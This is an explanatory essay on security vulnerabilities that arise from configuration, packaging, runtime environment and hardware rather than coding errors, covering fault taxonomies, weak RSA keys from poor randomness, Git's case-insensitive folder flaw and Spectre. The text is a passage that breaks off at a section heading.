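# Software vulnerabilities without coding errors: runtime environment, packaging, installation and the limits of code review

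## From source code to a running program

A software vulnerability is a property of a computer system that lets someone break its security policy, the written or implied rules about who may do what. Many vulnerabilities begin as mistakes in source code, the text that programmers write. Others appear in programs that do exactly what their specification requires, and are caused by the machine, the other software on it, the way the program was packaged, or the settings chosen during installation. People who examine only the source code tend to miss these.

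A small file viewer is designed to receive the name of a file, open the file and send back its contents, and the programmer has implemented this without a mistake. One person installs it on a laptop, where it answers only requests from the laptop itself and runs under the owner's ordinary account. The owner uses it to read personal notes in a browser. Someone else installs the same source code on a company server, where it runs as administrator and answers requests from the whole internet, so a stranger can use it to read the payroll.

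### What differs between the two machines

Part of the difference comes from the account that runs the program. For every file, an operating system records permissions, which specify the accounts that may read, change or run it. *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Krsul's 1998 doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, states that on Unix and Windows NT a program inherits all the privileges of the user who runs it. So when the viewer on the laptop tries to open another person's private file, the operating system refuses and the viewer returns an error. On the server, the viewer runs under an administrator account (called "root" on Unix), for which the operating system waives almost all of these checks. The same instruction can therefore open the payroll, the stored passwords and nearly everything else on the disk.

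The remaining difference is in how the viewer uses the network. A network port is a numbered entry point on a machine, where a program waits for messages from other programs. Python's *http.server*, a small file server that comes with the Python programming language and is a real program much like the viewer, waits at port 8000 unless the user picks another number. A program must also wait on one or more of the machine's network connections, or interfaces. One of these, called localhost, carries only traffic from the machine to itself. The viewer uses only localhost on the laptop but every interface on the server. Using every interface does not automatically make a program reachable from the internet, since a firewall (a filter for network traffic) may still block outsiders, but nothing blocks them on this company's server.

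The runtime environment is everything outside a program that affects it while it runs: hardware, operating system, files, network and other programs. It includes accounts, permissions, interfaces, firewalls and even the contents of a folder. For example, Python's server gives out the files in one chosen folder, but it also follows symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file somewhere else. If the chosen folder contains such a link, the server can give out a file from outside that folder. One has to look at the disk to find out whether there is a link.

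### Why the definition refers to a policy

Whether the server's settings create a vulnerability depends on the rule about who may read its files. A museum might install the viewer on a machine that holds only scans for the public, and open it to the whole internet. A stranger who downloads a scan is then doing what the museum wants, even though the request and reply look just like those on the company server and the program executes the same instructions.

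In medical imaging, for example, hospital devices exchange X-rays and other scans through a standard protocol called DICOM, which makes proof of identity optional and lets servers ignore it. A server that gives scans to any device that requests them may break no rule on a closed hospital network where every device belongs to the radiology department, but it almost certainly does on the open internet. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for such servers. After discarding decoys and other false signals, they found 3,979 services that accepted connections without a login or encryption. They sent only a greeting and a connectivity test and never requested patient records, so the figure counts services that accept connections from strangers, not confirmed leaks.

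For this reason, the standard definitions are based on policy. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, uses the term in *Vulnerability* for any circumstances that let someone break an "explicit or implicit" security policy. Its list of causes includes software defects, configuration decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) also covers vulnerabilities in design, implementation, operation and management.

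The word "implicit" matters here because probably nobody at the company wrote down that strangers may not read the payroll. Krsul separated the policy that an operating system can enforce from the expected policy, the rules that users take for granted. For instance, people expect a web browser to leave alone any files that it does not manage, yet the operating system lets the browser read and change whatever its user could. On the company server, an administrator may read every file and the viewer runs as administrator, so the stranger who reads the payroll violates the expected policy but not the operating system's own rules.

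An earlier definition, given by Bishop and Bailey in 1996 and quoted by Krsul, is more formal. A computer moves from state to state, and a security policy classifies each state as authorized or unauthorized. An authorized state is vulnerable if permitted steps lead from it to an unauthorized one. The company server fits this definition well. While the viewer is running and nobody has sent it a request, the state is authorized. When a request arrives, the viewer answers it, which is a permitted step because answering requests is what the viewer is for. A stranger now has the payroll, and that state is unauthorized. No step involved a malfunction, so the fault is emergent (it appears although the software performs as specified) and there is no coding fault to find.

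Krsul objected that nobody can in practice label all the states of a real Unix or Windows machine, because the right labels depend on each program's purpose, surroundings and users. Krsul therefore defined a vulnerability more loosely, as an error in the specification, development or configuration of software such that running it can violate the policy, whether or not anyone has stated that policy explicitly. The drawback is that a judgment about whether software is vulnerable can be no clearer than the policy it relies on.

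People can also disagree about whose vulnerability it is. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main international catalog of publicly known vulnerabilities, contain the same policy-based definition as CERT/CC's page. Under these rules, the organizations that assign catalog numbers should treat insecure default settings (the values a program uses when the person installing it chooses nothing) as vulnerabilities, although they may exempt defaults that are widely known and consistently documented. They should not treat a well-documented change from the default as a vulnerability if an authorized user made it.

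By this standard, the catalog should have an entry if the viewer shipped open to everyone with no warning in the manual, but not if it shipped with a local-only default and the company's own staff opened it to the internet. The payroll is equally exposed in both cases. It is reasonable for the catalog to record only flaws in products, but the company needs to know whether its own server is exposed.

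### The path from source to running program

Six steps lie between the programmer's text and the program that answers the stranger.

| Step | What happens to the viewer | Who decides | Trace in the viewer's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The programmer writes the source code and picks the default settings | Programmer | Yes |
| Compiling | A compiler translates the source into instructions for a type of processor | Programmer or packager | Seldom; compiler options usually sit in separate build files |
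| Packaging | The packager bundles the compiled program with a settings file and an installation script | Packager | No |
| Installing | The installer copies the files onto a machine and gives them owners and permissions | Installer, or the packager's script | No |
| Configuring | Someone sets the address, the port and the account | Installer or operator | The default at most, never the choice |
| Running | The operating system starts the viewer alongside whatever else is on the machine | Operator | No |

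One person might fill all of these roles, as the laptop's owner might, but on a company server they may be four people who have never met. They pass along an artifact, which is the thing that is delivered and run, such as a compiled program or a package. The person who installed the software on the company's server probably handled only the package and never opened the source.

The table's last column slightly oversimplifies default settings. Python's file server listens on all interfaces by default, and a start-up option restricts it to localhost. A reader of the source can find both the default and the option, but not whether a particular user set the option when starting the server. According to Python's manual, the server performs only basic security checks and is unsuitable for production use, but nothing stops a user from running it in production anyway.

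Sometimes the decision is in the code, where a tool can catch it. precli, a program that scans source code for risky patterns, prints a warning when Python code contains an instruction to listen on every interface. Its advice makes an exception for applications designed to be reachable from anywhere, so a person still has to judge whether the line is acceptable. Such lines are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers that connect AI models to tools and data, put unauthenticated exposure at 6.8% and traced most of the evidence to three recurring lines. One makes the server listen on all interfaces, another lets web pages from any site contact it, and the third switches off the login. Programmers mostly get these lines from the templates and frameworks they start with, so they may never have consciously made a choice that is plain in the source.

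Packagers can change a program's defaults without changing its source code. A user of the database MongoDB reported that its package for Debian, a version of Linux, came with a settings file that lacked the line restricting the database to localhost. A fresh installation therefore listened on every network interface. MongoDB resolved the report, labelled "Packaging" and "Security", in a test release of version 2.6. According to MongoDB's *Network and Configuration Hardening*, from version 2.6 to version 3.4 only installations from the official packages for two families of Linux were restricted to localhost by default. The same version of MongoDB could therefore have different network defaults depending on which download a user installed.

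MongoDB later moved the restriction into the program itself, where anyone reading the source could see it. *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) records the change. Operators can still override the restriction, and the current manual, *Network and Configuration Hardening for Self-Managed Deployments*, warns them to secure the database before giving it a public address.

The later steps alone can cause all of the company server's problems. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) compared two variants of AI-written web applications and confirmed 75 security findings, of which 48 were misconfigurations. Two kinds of finding were identical in both variants: the application ran as root, and it listened on all interfaces. Both came from the container, the sealed bundle of program and supporting files in which the researchers ran each variant, so the study treats them as properties of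 the deployment. A judgment of the applications' code based on the raw total would therefore include problems caused by the container.

Many organizations now write their installation decisions in files that a machine can carry out, a practice called "infrastructure as code". People can then read the choice of account or network address, but these files are separate from the program's source, so a reviewer who receives only the source will not see that choice. A file that works may still not comply with the policy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of AI-written software, cites a finding that more than 90% of AI-generated files of this type could be deployed, but fewer than 10% passed the security compliance check.

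### Reading the code and inspecting the machine

In code review, people or tools examine source code but not the installed system. The viewer's source code is the same on the laptop and the server, so a reviewer can give only one verdict for both. A careful reviewer would notice that the viewer has no login and ask where it will run, but someone else has to answer that.

An audit of an installed system starts from the machine. The auditor checks which account runs the viewer, which ports are open and to whom, what permissions the files carry and which settings are in force, then compares all this with the policy. The laptop passes and the company server fails. (A "code audit", despite the name, is a thorough code review.)

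Testing the program before release may not reveal these vulnerabilities either. Krsul pointed out that common testing methods miss vulnerabilities that come from mistaken assumptions about the environment, because a program behaves correctly whenever the test environment meets those assumptions. The viewer's programmer presumably tested it on a laptop, under an ordinary account, from a browser on the same machine, where every test would have passed.

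## How correct code can produce an insecure system

The file viewer on the company server met its specification and still exposed the payroll, which makes the fault emergent. The term comes from Aslam, Krsul and Spafford, three researchers at Purdue University who were building a database of Unix security flaws and wanted each flaw to have exactly one place in it. *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults* (1996) divides the flaws into coding faults and emergent faults.

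Coding faults enter during software development. They include mistakes in program logic, as well as design errors and wrong or missing requirements. An emergent fault can arise because someone installed the program badly or combined it with an incompatible product, or because the programmer did not understand the limits of the components the program calls at run time.

Under this definition, a program can match its specification exactly and still contain a coding fault. If a hospital forgets to ask for a login and a programmer builds its records system without one, the system has a coding fault because a requirement was missing. Critics could object that one can describe almost any emergent fault as a missing requirement.

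Emergent faults are either configuration errors or environment faults. A configuration error occurs when a program is installed in the wrong place, with the wrong settings or with the wrong permissions. An environment fault arises from how correct software interacts with a particular machine or with other correct software. *A Taxonomy of Security Faults in the UNIX Operating System*, Aslam's 1995 master's thesis, still had three top-level groups: operational faults (which included configuration errors), coding faults and environment faults. Grouping configuration errors with environment faults makes sense for anyone interested in code review, because in both cases a reviewer can compare the source code with its specification and find nothing wrong.

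### Questions for sorting a flaw

Aslam and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions for each class, and a yes to any of them puts the flaw in that class. The table lists some of the questions in simpler words.

| Class | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding fault: condition validation error | Did the program read or write beyond a valid memory address? Did it accept malformed input? Did it fail to authenticate someone properly? | uux let remote users run a short list of permitted commands, but its check overlooked two of the characters that can separate one command from the next |
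| Coding fault: synchronization error | Can someone exploit a gap in time between two operations? | xterm, a terminal window, checked that a user could write to a log file and opened the file a moment later, so the user could swap the file in between |
| Emergent fault: configuration error | Did someone install a program in the wrong place, with the wrong settings, or with permissions that violate the security policy? | tftp, described below |
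| Emergent fault: environment fault | Does the failure come from an interaction between correct modules? Does it occur only on a specific machine under a particular configuration? Does the environment differ from the one the software was designed for? | Two correct parts of the SunOS operating system together gave users privileges they should not have had |

The program tftp copies files between machines over a network without requiring a password. At some sites, administrators had set it up in a way that let any internet user access any file on the machine. They should have started it with chroot, a Unix command that restricts a program to the files in one folder. With that restriction, tftp is a reasonable way to distribute public files. The program does the same thing with or without chroot, so reading its source code would not have revealed which sites were exposed.

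The questions put tftp neatly into one category, at least if one asks the configuration questions first. They work less well for the viewer, which fits more than one. It has a configuration error because someone gave it the wrong settings on the company server. It also has an environment fault because that server differs from the laptop the programmer had in mind. Arguably it has a condition validation error too, because it never authenticates anybody. The categories overlap because each answer depends on a view of what the program was supposed to handle by itself.

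### Correct under which assumptions?

That view can be made explicit. Call the program P and the security policy S. Let A be the list of environment assumptions, the conditions that the runtime environment must meet for the program to be secure. Then P is correct with respect to S under A if this statement is true:

*For every environment E, if E satisfies A, then P running in E never violates S.*

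An emergent fault is a true statement of this form combined with an actual environment in which A is false and P violates S.

Let S be the rule that the viewer sends a file only to people who are allowed to read it. Let A be the assumption that everyone who can reach the viewer is allowed to read every file that its account can open. The viewer can send only files that its account can open, and only to people who can reach it. If A is true, all of those people are allowed to read those files, so the viewer never violates S.

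The laptop satisfies A because only the owner can reach the viewer. The museum's machine also satisfies A because, although anybody can reach the viewer, every file is public. The company server does not satisfy A. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to the server because it covers only environments where A is true.

A false assumption is not always dangerous. The viewer's manual might state the stricter assumption that only the machine's owner can reach the viewer. The museum would violate that assumption without causing harm. Manual writers often have good reason to be stricter than necessary, because an installer can check a simple rule about network access more easily than a rule about every possible visitor's rights to every file.

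Krsul proposed writing down each such assumption as an object, an attribute of that object and a constraint on the attribute. The object might be a file, the attribute its name, and the constraint that the name refers to an actual file, not a symbolic link. Nobody can list the infinitely many assumptions behind a program, but Krsul found that a few common ones were responsible for a significant share of known vulnerabilities. In *On Vulnerabilities, Constraints and Assumptions*, Bazaz and Arthur later built a taxonomy on the similar idea that people exploit software by violating the constraints that a computer's resources impose and the assumptions that programmers make about using those resources.

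Under this definition, nearly every program is correct if one may choose A freely. For example, if we assume that no remote user ever sends either of the two characters that uux's check overlooks, that part of uux is correct, and the flaw becomes an emergent fault in an environment where some user does send them. This assumption is unreasonable because uux exists to take commands from remote users and has to cope with what they send.

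At the other extreme, A is empty, and a program counts as correct only if it is secure in every possible environment. Every emergent fault is then a coding fault. People who disagree about whether "no coding error" is ever an accurate description mostly disagree about what A may contain.

### The case for calling them all coding errors

Du and Mathur (1998), in *Vulnerability Testing of Software System Using Fault Injection*, come close to leaving A empty. They wanted to test programs by deliberately disturbing their environment, and for that purpose they needed a definition of a secure program. The argument against emergent faults that follows from their definition has five steps:

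1. Programmers make assumptions about the environment in which their program will run.
2. The program shares that environment with other users and programs. Any of them, including malicious users, may change it and make the assumptions false.
3. A secure program "tolerates environment perturbations without any security violation".
4. In every supposed emergent fault, the program met a condition that its programmer had not expected, and the result was a security violation.
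5. So the program was not secure, and the precaution it lacked is an error in its code.

Du and Mathur state the first three steps themselves. The last two apply their definition to the cases that Aslam and colleagues call emergent.

In many cases the argument is convincing. One example is a program that runs a file, assuming it belongs to the person who started the program. If a malicious user has put a different file in its place, the program carries out that user's commands. There is a case for blaming the program rather than the state of the disk, because the program could have checked the file's owner before running it, and people who write programs for shared machines should expect other users to create files.

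Some evidence also suggests that programmers leave out such checks more from ignorance than from judgment. Krsul informally asked about 50 commercial developers and students close to graduation in the United States and Bolivia whether their programs verified their assumptions about the environment. About 10% said that they knew the necessary checks and performed them, another 40% admitted that they did not perform them, and 50% did not know what the checks were. The poll was small and was not presented as representative.

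*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference on terminology by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives a more general version of the argument. It says that something outside a system can harm it only if there is already a fault inside, which it calls a vulnerability. If the stranger on the internet is the external cause, then something inside the system must already have been wrong.

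### Where the argument fails

Something was wrong beforehand, but not necessarily in the code. Avižienis and colleagues define a system by its boundary, with everything outside it being the environment. The company's network settings are outside a boundary drawn around the viewer's source code but inside one drawn around the installed server, where they can be the internal fault that the argument requires. They also recognize that vulnerabilities can arise during operation as well as development, and they class wrong parameter settings as operational faults. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge which cause to blame.

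Step 3 is too strong if one takes it literally. No program can tolerate every possible disturbance, because it needs something to work with. Krsul sorted programmers' assumptions by whether anyone could check them:

- Programmers have to take some for granted, such as that the operating system and the programming language do what they are supposed to do. If one of these is false, the vulnerability is in the operating system or the compiler, and not in the program.
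- No procedure can settle others when the program starts, for example that a machine will never run out of memory during a long and complex job.
- The rest are checkable. Sometimes the programmer could add the check, and sometimes the programming language offers no way to express it, although the compiler could do the job.

Du and Mathur's argument works well for assumptions that the programmer could have checked, but not for those that no programmer can check. They make an uncheckable assumption themselves when they treat a program's own data as private, provided that the operating system keeps other programs out of its memory.

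The viewer's problem is different because the program cannot detect whether it should follow the museum's policy or the company's. Checking the network, the account and the file's owner would not help, because the difference lies in what each organization wants. The programmer could add a login, and probably should, but someone at each site must then decide who gets a password. The museum will want to switch the login off, and the company could do the same by mistake. A better program makes this mistake less likely, but the people who install it must still decide who gets access.

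### What Du and Mathur counted

Du and Mathur also examined the 195 entries in a vulnerability database at Purdue that covered several operating systems, including Windows NT, Solaris and Linux.

| Entries | How Du and Mathur treated them |
|---|---|
| 26 | Excluded for lack of information |
| 22 | Excluded as design errors |
| 5 | Excluded as configuration errors |
| 81 | Indirect environment faults: 51 from user input, 17 from environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts), 8 from network input and 5 from file input |
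| 48 | Direct environment faults: 42 involving the file system, 5 the network and 1 another process |
| 13 | Other causes, such as typing mistakes in the code |

By their own definition, an "environment fault" is any disturbance in a program's surroundings that the program ought to tolerate. An indirect fault enters the program as data. A direct fault, such as a file with the wrong owner, remains outside the program and causes damage when the program uses the file. The two kinds account for 129 (91%) of the 142 entries that remained after the exclusions.

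Du and Mathur attribute 91% of the 142 entries to the environment, but they define "environment" as everything outside the program's own code and data, including whatever the user types. One of their examples is a network message that is too long for the space the program has reserved for it. Most programmers would call the missing length check an ordinary bug, and Aslam and colleagues would classify it as a coding fault. Without the 51 cases of user input, the environment's share falls to 55% of the 142 entries. The count therefore shows neither that nine out of ten vulnerabilities come from the environment nor that nine out of ten supposed environment problems are really coding errors.

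Du and Mathur kept only flaws that showed up directly as incorrect code in the application. They excluded configuration errors from the start, so every case in the final count was a coding error by selection. The sample therefore cannot show that emergent faults are really coding errors. It does show that many coding errors in this database involved the way a program dealt with things outside itself, which is a good reason to test for such errors.

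The 5 excluded entries do not show that configuration errors are rare. They are about 3% of the 169 entries with enough information to classify, whereas misconfigurations made up most of the findings in the study of AI-written web applications described earlier. The two studies measured different things. A database of flaws in widely used software is unlikely to record one site's badly configured file server, but people who examine running applications often find such mistakes.

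### One flaw in several classes

Matt Bishop and David Bailey attacked the taxonomy from another side in 1996. Krsul quotes their analysis of the xterm flaw, in which a user could swap the log file between the check and the moment of opening. Aslam and colleagues list it as a synchronization error. Bishop and Bailey pointed out that the answer depends on whose position one takes:

- For the attacking program, the problem is that a file has the wrong permissions, since the attacker is able to delete it. That is a configuration error.
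- For xterm, the problem is that it does not properly check the user's right to the file at the moment of access, which is a condition validation error.
- For the operating system, the problem is that it lets other operations come between the check and the opening of the file. That is a synchronization error.

This disagreement is about more than labels, because the answers fall on both sides of the line between coding faults and emergent faults. Two of the answers imply a change to the source code, and one implies a change to the permissions on a folder. Either change might well have stopped the attack.

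Krsul's revised scheme is meant to remove the ambiguity by using four questions in a fixed order, moving to the next only if the answer is no. Did the vulnerability result from a design flaw, including a designer's wrong idea of the environment? Did the programmer make a simplifying assumption about the environment that turned out to be false? Is there a programming error? Would correcting the configuration remove the vulnerability?

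Each flaw now gets one answer, but that answer can depend on what the designer was thinking. If the viewer's designer assumed it would run only on private laptops, the exposure on the company server is a design flaw, and the classification stops before the question about configuration. If the designer had servers in mind and expected administrators to restrict access, the same exposure is a configuration error. Krsul criticized another classification for requiring knowledge of the programmer's state of mind, and that criticism partly applies here too.

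In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) classified 50 documented flaws by how and when each entered the system and where in the system it appeared. Of these, 22 entered with the requirements, specification or design, 15 with the source code, 1 with the compiled code, 3 during maintenance and 9 during operation. They chose the cases for variety and warned against drawing conclusions from the proportions.

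Where good records exist, the date a flaw entered the system is probably more objective than a verdict about correctness, but a scheme based on dates has no natural place for an emergent fault. When the source code clearly implements the specification, Landwehr and colleagues assign the flaw to the specification. When they cannot confirm what the specification required, they assign it to the source code. All nine flaws they date to the operational phase are malicious programs: viruses, Trojan horses (harmful programs that pose as useful ones) and a time bomb. They classed a security breach caused by wrong permissions on a mail directory as a source code flaw, although Aslam and colleagues' questions would make it a configuration error if an installer had set the permissions. Landwehr and colleagues knew about the problem, since their scheme for locations mentions administrators who fail to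 specify a secure initial configuration, but they had no separate date for it.

### Judging the assumption instead of the flaw

These classifications are easier to use if one first writes down the assumption that turned out to be false, then asks whether it was reasonable, who stated it and who could have checked it. The answers usually show who should fix the vulnerability, even when people disagree about how to classify it.

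What is reasonable depends on where the software is supposed to run. Landwehr and colleagues note that letting users install their own programs seems unsafe on an air traffic control system, but that banning it would be ridiculous on a personal computer. What is reasonable can also change over time. Bishop recounts in *Reflections on UNIX Vulnerabilities* that Unix was developed in a friendly, collaborative environment, and that its vulnerabilities became a problem as it spread to less friendly places. An assumption that was sensible among colleagues may be reckless on the internet even if the code has not changed, so whoever moves the software has to consider again what is reasonable.

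If the assumption was reasonable, blame depends partly on whether anyone passed it on. Avižienis and colleagues say that a proper security specification describes the system's operating environment and the kinds of fault to expect there, and that an omission from that description is itself a fault. Suppose the viewer's manual warns that anyone who can reach the program can read any file its account can open. An installer who ignores the warning has made a configuration error. Without the warning, the developers share the blame, and one can fairly call the omission a missing requirement. That would make it a coding fault under Aslam and colleagues' definition, even though the program's instructions are the same in both cases.

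Finally, someone must have been able to check. The program that ran another user's file could have looked up the file's owner when it ran the file, so the repair belongs in the code. Each site running tftp could see whether it had started the program with chroot, but tftp's programmers could not. The viewer's programmer could not have checked the company's policy on payroll data either, but could have made the program refuse outside connections until somebody deliberately allowed them. More than one person may therefore have something to repair, and the programmer is still responsible for a careless default even if the company also made a mistake.

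So "no coding error" can be accurate, as long as it means "no coding error under these assumptions and this policy". Without the assumptions it is close to meaningless, because almost any program can be called correct or incorrect depending on how much is assumed.

The hardest cases are those in which no one was aware of the whole assumption. In the SunOS example, each component met its specification, but the two interacted in a way that no one had considered. The developers of either component could have reviewed their own code carefully and found nothing to fix. To find the problem, someone had to examine both components together on a machine running both, and nobody was responsible for doing that.

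## Assumptions about the machine and the surrounding software

Even a single correct program can produce an environment fault if the machine lacks something the programmer took for granted. For example, tens of thousands of routers, firewalls and other network devices had encryption keys that strangers could work out, because the devices generated the keys before they had collected enough randomness.

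### Keys generated too soon

A server proves its identity with a public key, which it gives to everyone, and a private key, which it keeps secret. In RSA, a widely used method, the main part of the public key is a number N, the product of two large random primes p and q. Anyone who knows p and q can compute the private key. Multiplying p and q is easy, but as of 2012 nobody had publicly recovered them from a properly generated N of 1,024 bits, or about 300 digits.

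Finding a factor that two numbers share is much easier. Take two devices with the public numbers 143 and 187. Euclid's method finds their largest common factor by repeated division:

- 187 divided by 143 leaves 44.
- 143 divided by 44 leaves 11.
- 44 divided by 11 leaves 0, so the common factor is 11.

So 143 = 11 × 13 and 187 = 11 × 17, which exposes both keys. The private key is the number d for which e × d is one more than a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1), where e is a public number that many keys can share. If e is 7, the first device's private key is 103, because 7 × 103 = 721, which is one more than 6 × 120. The second device's is 23, because 7 × 23 = 161, which is one more than 160.

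Apart from its size, 143 has no flaw as an RSA modulus when examined alone. It is the product of two different primes, as RSA requires, and a test of the device that produced it would find no problem. The weakness appears only when someone compares it with 187, which shares the prime factor 11.

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues made that comparison for the whole internet in *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012). In October 2011 they used 25 rented cloud machines to try every public address under IPv4, the older and more common addressing system, and collected keys from 12.8 million machines that used TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. In early 2012 they did the same for SSH, a protocol for logging in to a machine remotely, and reached 10.2 million machines. These scans and an older public collection gave them about 11 million different RSA numbers. Checking every pair separately would have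 taken 30 years. They used a faster algorithm, which in effect compares each number with the product of all the others, and finished in five and a half hours on one processor core.

| Problem | TLS machines | SSH machines |
|---|---|---|
| Same key as another machine, in a way that looked unsafe | 5.57% | 9.60% |
| RSA private key computable from a shared factor | 0.50% (64,081) | 0.03% (2,459) |
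| DSA private key computable from repeated randomness in signatures | Not measured | 1.03% (105,728) |

Most of the 5.57% had keys that a manufacturer had put on every device of a model. Poor randomness had caused only 0.34% of TLS machines to generate the same key as another machine. DSA, in the last row, is a signature method that needs a new random number for every signature. If a device uses the same number for two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can compute its private key. Even a well-made DSA key is therefore unsafe on a device that later runs short of randomness.

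Banks and email providers were at little risk because almost all the weak keys belonged to devices such as routers and firewalls, according to Princeton CITP's *New research*. Heninger and colleagues identified vulnerable products from 54 manufacturers. In the most extreme case, 576 IBM server management devices had built their keys from only nine primes, which can be paired in only 36 ways.

### Where the randomness should have come from

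An operating system collects randomness from events that outsiders cannot predict, such as keystrokes and the exact timing of disk reads. A desktop computer has plenty of these. A router has no keyboard, often no disk and sometimes no working clock, yet many routers generate their cryptographic keys the first time someone switches them on. Linux systems usually save some randomness at shutdown for the next start, but a new device has none saved from an earlier shutdown.

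To test this explanation, Heninger and colleagues took an ordinary PC running Linux, disabled the sources of randomness that a simple device might lack, and started it 1,000 times. Each time, they read from the random number generator when the SSH server would normally start. The generator produced the same stream of numbers on every start. Only the position in the stream varied, so the 1,000 starts gave 27 different results, and the most common one came up 23.7% of the time. In a typical start, Linux did not add the randomness it had collected to this generator until 66 seconds had passed, long after the SSH server had read from it.

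This explains identical keys, but not keys that share one prime and differ in the other. The researchers traced those to OpenSSL, a popular cryptographic library, which repeatedly mixes the current time, in whole seconds, into its random numbers while it generates a key. Two devices that begin in the same state at the same second therefore find the same p. If the clock moves to the next second while they are searching for q, small differences in speed can lead them to different values. The researchers generated 14 million keys under controlled conditions, and the results were consistent with this explanation. Mixing in the time was a sensible precaution, but it made some of these keys easier to break, because anyone can easily compute both private keys from two public keys that share only one prime, but cannot do so from two identical public keys.

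People at every level falsely assumed that the operating system already had enough randomness when a program asked for some. Linux offered programs two sources. /dev/random made a program wait until enough randomness was available, which on a router could mean waiting forever, while /dev/urandom returned output immediately, whether or not there was enough. The Linux documentation advised against using /dev/urandom for long-lived keys, but every open-source program that the researchers examined used it by default. A comment in the code of Dropbear, a small SSH server common on such devices, says that /dev/random "is too much hassle" and that a lack of randomness is the system developers' own fault. The device makers assumed that standard software would work on their hardware.

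The main change was in the hardware, as manufacturers put PC software into boxes with no keyboard or disk. In 2009, the Linux developers had also begun to phase out another source of randomness, the timing of interrupts (signals from hardware that needs attention), apparently because attackers might observe or control some of them. That was a reasonable security decision for most machines, but it probably left small devices with even less randomness.

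/dev/urandom gave programs no way to find out whether it was ready, so even a careful programmer who used it could not have checked. One could still call its use a coding fault, since the programmers had ignored the documentation. The Linux developers could have provided a signal that it was ready, and the manufacturers could have generated a few thousand keys on finished devices and looked for repeats. Heninger and colleagues recommended both, along with a generator that makes programs wait only until it has collected enough randomness to start.

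*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, reports that Linux developers later patched the gap at start-up. In *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*, the security company Bitsight reports that among 10 million RSA keys drawn from each year's data, the number sharing a factor fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021. Earlier studies had already reported most of the devices that still had such keys, and correcting the source code does not fix a router that nobody updates.

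### Two names for one folder

Git, a program that records changes to source code, keeps its settings for each project in a folder called .git. These settings can name other programs for Git to run, such as a text editor. If a downloaded project could include its own .git folder, the project's author could choose which programs ran on the user's machine. Git therefore does not let a project contain files in .git. Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, explains this rule in a message quoted in *Git Case-Insensitive File Systems Vulnerability* (2014).

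Git's check looked only for the exact spelling .git, so a project could contain a folder called .Git. This is harmless on a typical Linux machine, where .git and .Git are different folders. Windows and Mac OS X usually ignore capitalization, so both names lead to the same folder. When a user downloaded a malicious project on such a system, Git overwrote the real settings with the project's version. According to LWN's *git* (2014), commands in those settings could then run with the user's privileges.

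Hamano (2014), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*, lists other spellings, besides those with capital letters, that led to .git. Windows recognizes a shortened form of some names, and HFS+, the Mac's file system, ignored certain Unicode characters. The repaired Git rejects every mixture of capital and small letters in .git on all machines. It rejects the other spellings where they are dangerous, and Linux users can turn on the same protection. Hamano also urged companies that host projects on Linux servers to update. Their servers were not at risk, but their customers might download a harmful project to Windows or a Mac.

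Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, closed its own report of the flaw, Danen's *CVE-2014-9390 git* (2014), with the status "NOTABUG". The reason, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2014-9390*, is that its default file systems distinguish capital from small letters. So the same source code required an urgent security release for some users and no action for others, and both decisions were reasonable. Red Hat's decision applies only to machines that keep the default, since a Linux user can also store a project on a disk that ignores case.

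Git's developers had assumed that two different spellings always mean two different files. That was true on the Linux machines for which they first wrote the program, but not on the Windows and Mac machines where people later began to use it. The case for a coding fault is stronger here than with the weak keys, because the way Windows treats capital letters was publicly known, and anyone who adapts a program for Windows can reasonably be expected to know it. Even so, the Git team learned of the problem from two developers of Mercurial, a rival program.

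### Correct code on a processor that works ahead

Spectre, a family of flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, arose from a much less obvious assumption, that an instruction leaves no trace when the processor cancels it.

Suppose a program holds a list of ten public numbers, with a secret number stored just after them in memory. When someone asks for an item, the program first checks that the position is between 1 and 10 and only then reads the number. This is what a careful programmer should write. But if the data needed for the check is slow to arrive, a modern processor predicts from earlier requests that the check will succeed and starts on the instructions that follow. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and the program continues as if those instructions had never run.

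The processor does not undo everything, however. It keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, and data loaded by a cancelled instruction can remain there. Suppose the program next uses the number it has read to look up an entry in a table. Someone asks for position 11, which holds a secret number, 7. The processor may briefly read the 7 and load entry 7 of the table before it cancels the work. Entry 7 is now quicker to read than the other entries. Another program that can measure this difference can determine that the secret is 7, although the first program correctly refused the request.

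A processor's manual specifies the results of instructions but contains few guarantees about how long they take or what they leave in the cache. By that standard, both the program and the processor were correct. Krsul's rule of blaming the component that failed to do its job does not work well here, because no component had clearly violated its specification. Programmers, compiler writers and operating system developers had assumed more than the manual guaranteed, and the processor designers had not warned them.

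Git ran into trouble on new kinds of machine, but these programs were running on the processors everyone had expected. Processors had worked ahead in this way for decades, and the only change was that researchers learned to read the traces. A code review in 2015 might have approved the check on the list, and it would have been right given what was known at the time.

In response, compiler writers and programmers added instructions that make the processor wait at sensitive points, browser makers gave web pages less precise clocks, and processor makers issued updates. These measures block only particular attacks, so researchers keep finding others. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a virtual machine (a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out) could read memory belonging to the software that hosted it. The attack worked against unmodified hosting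 software on several generations of AMD processors and some Intel ones.

### One word, two readings

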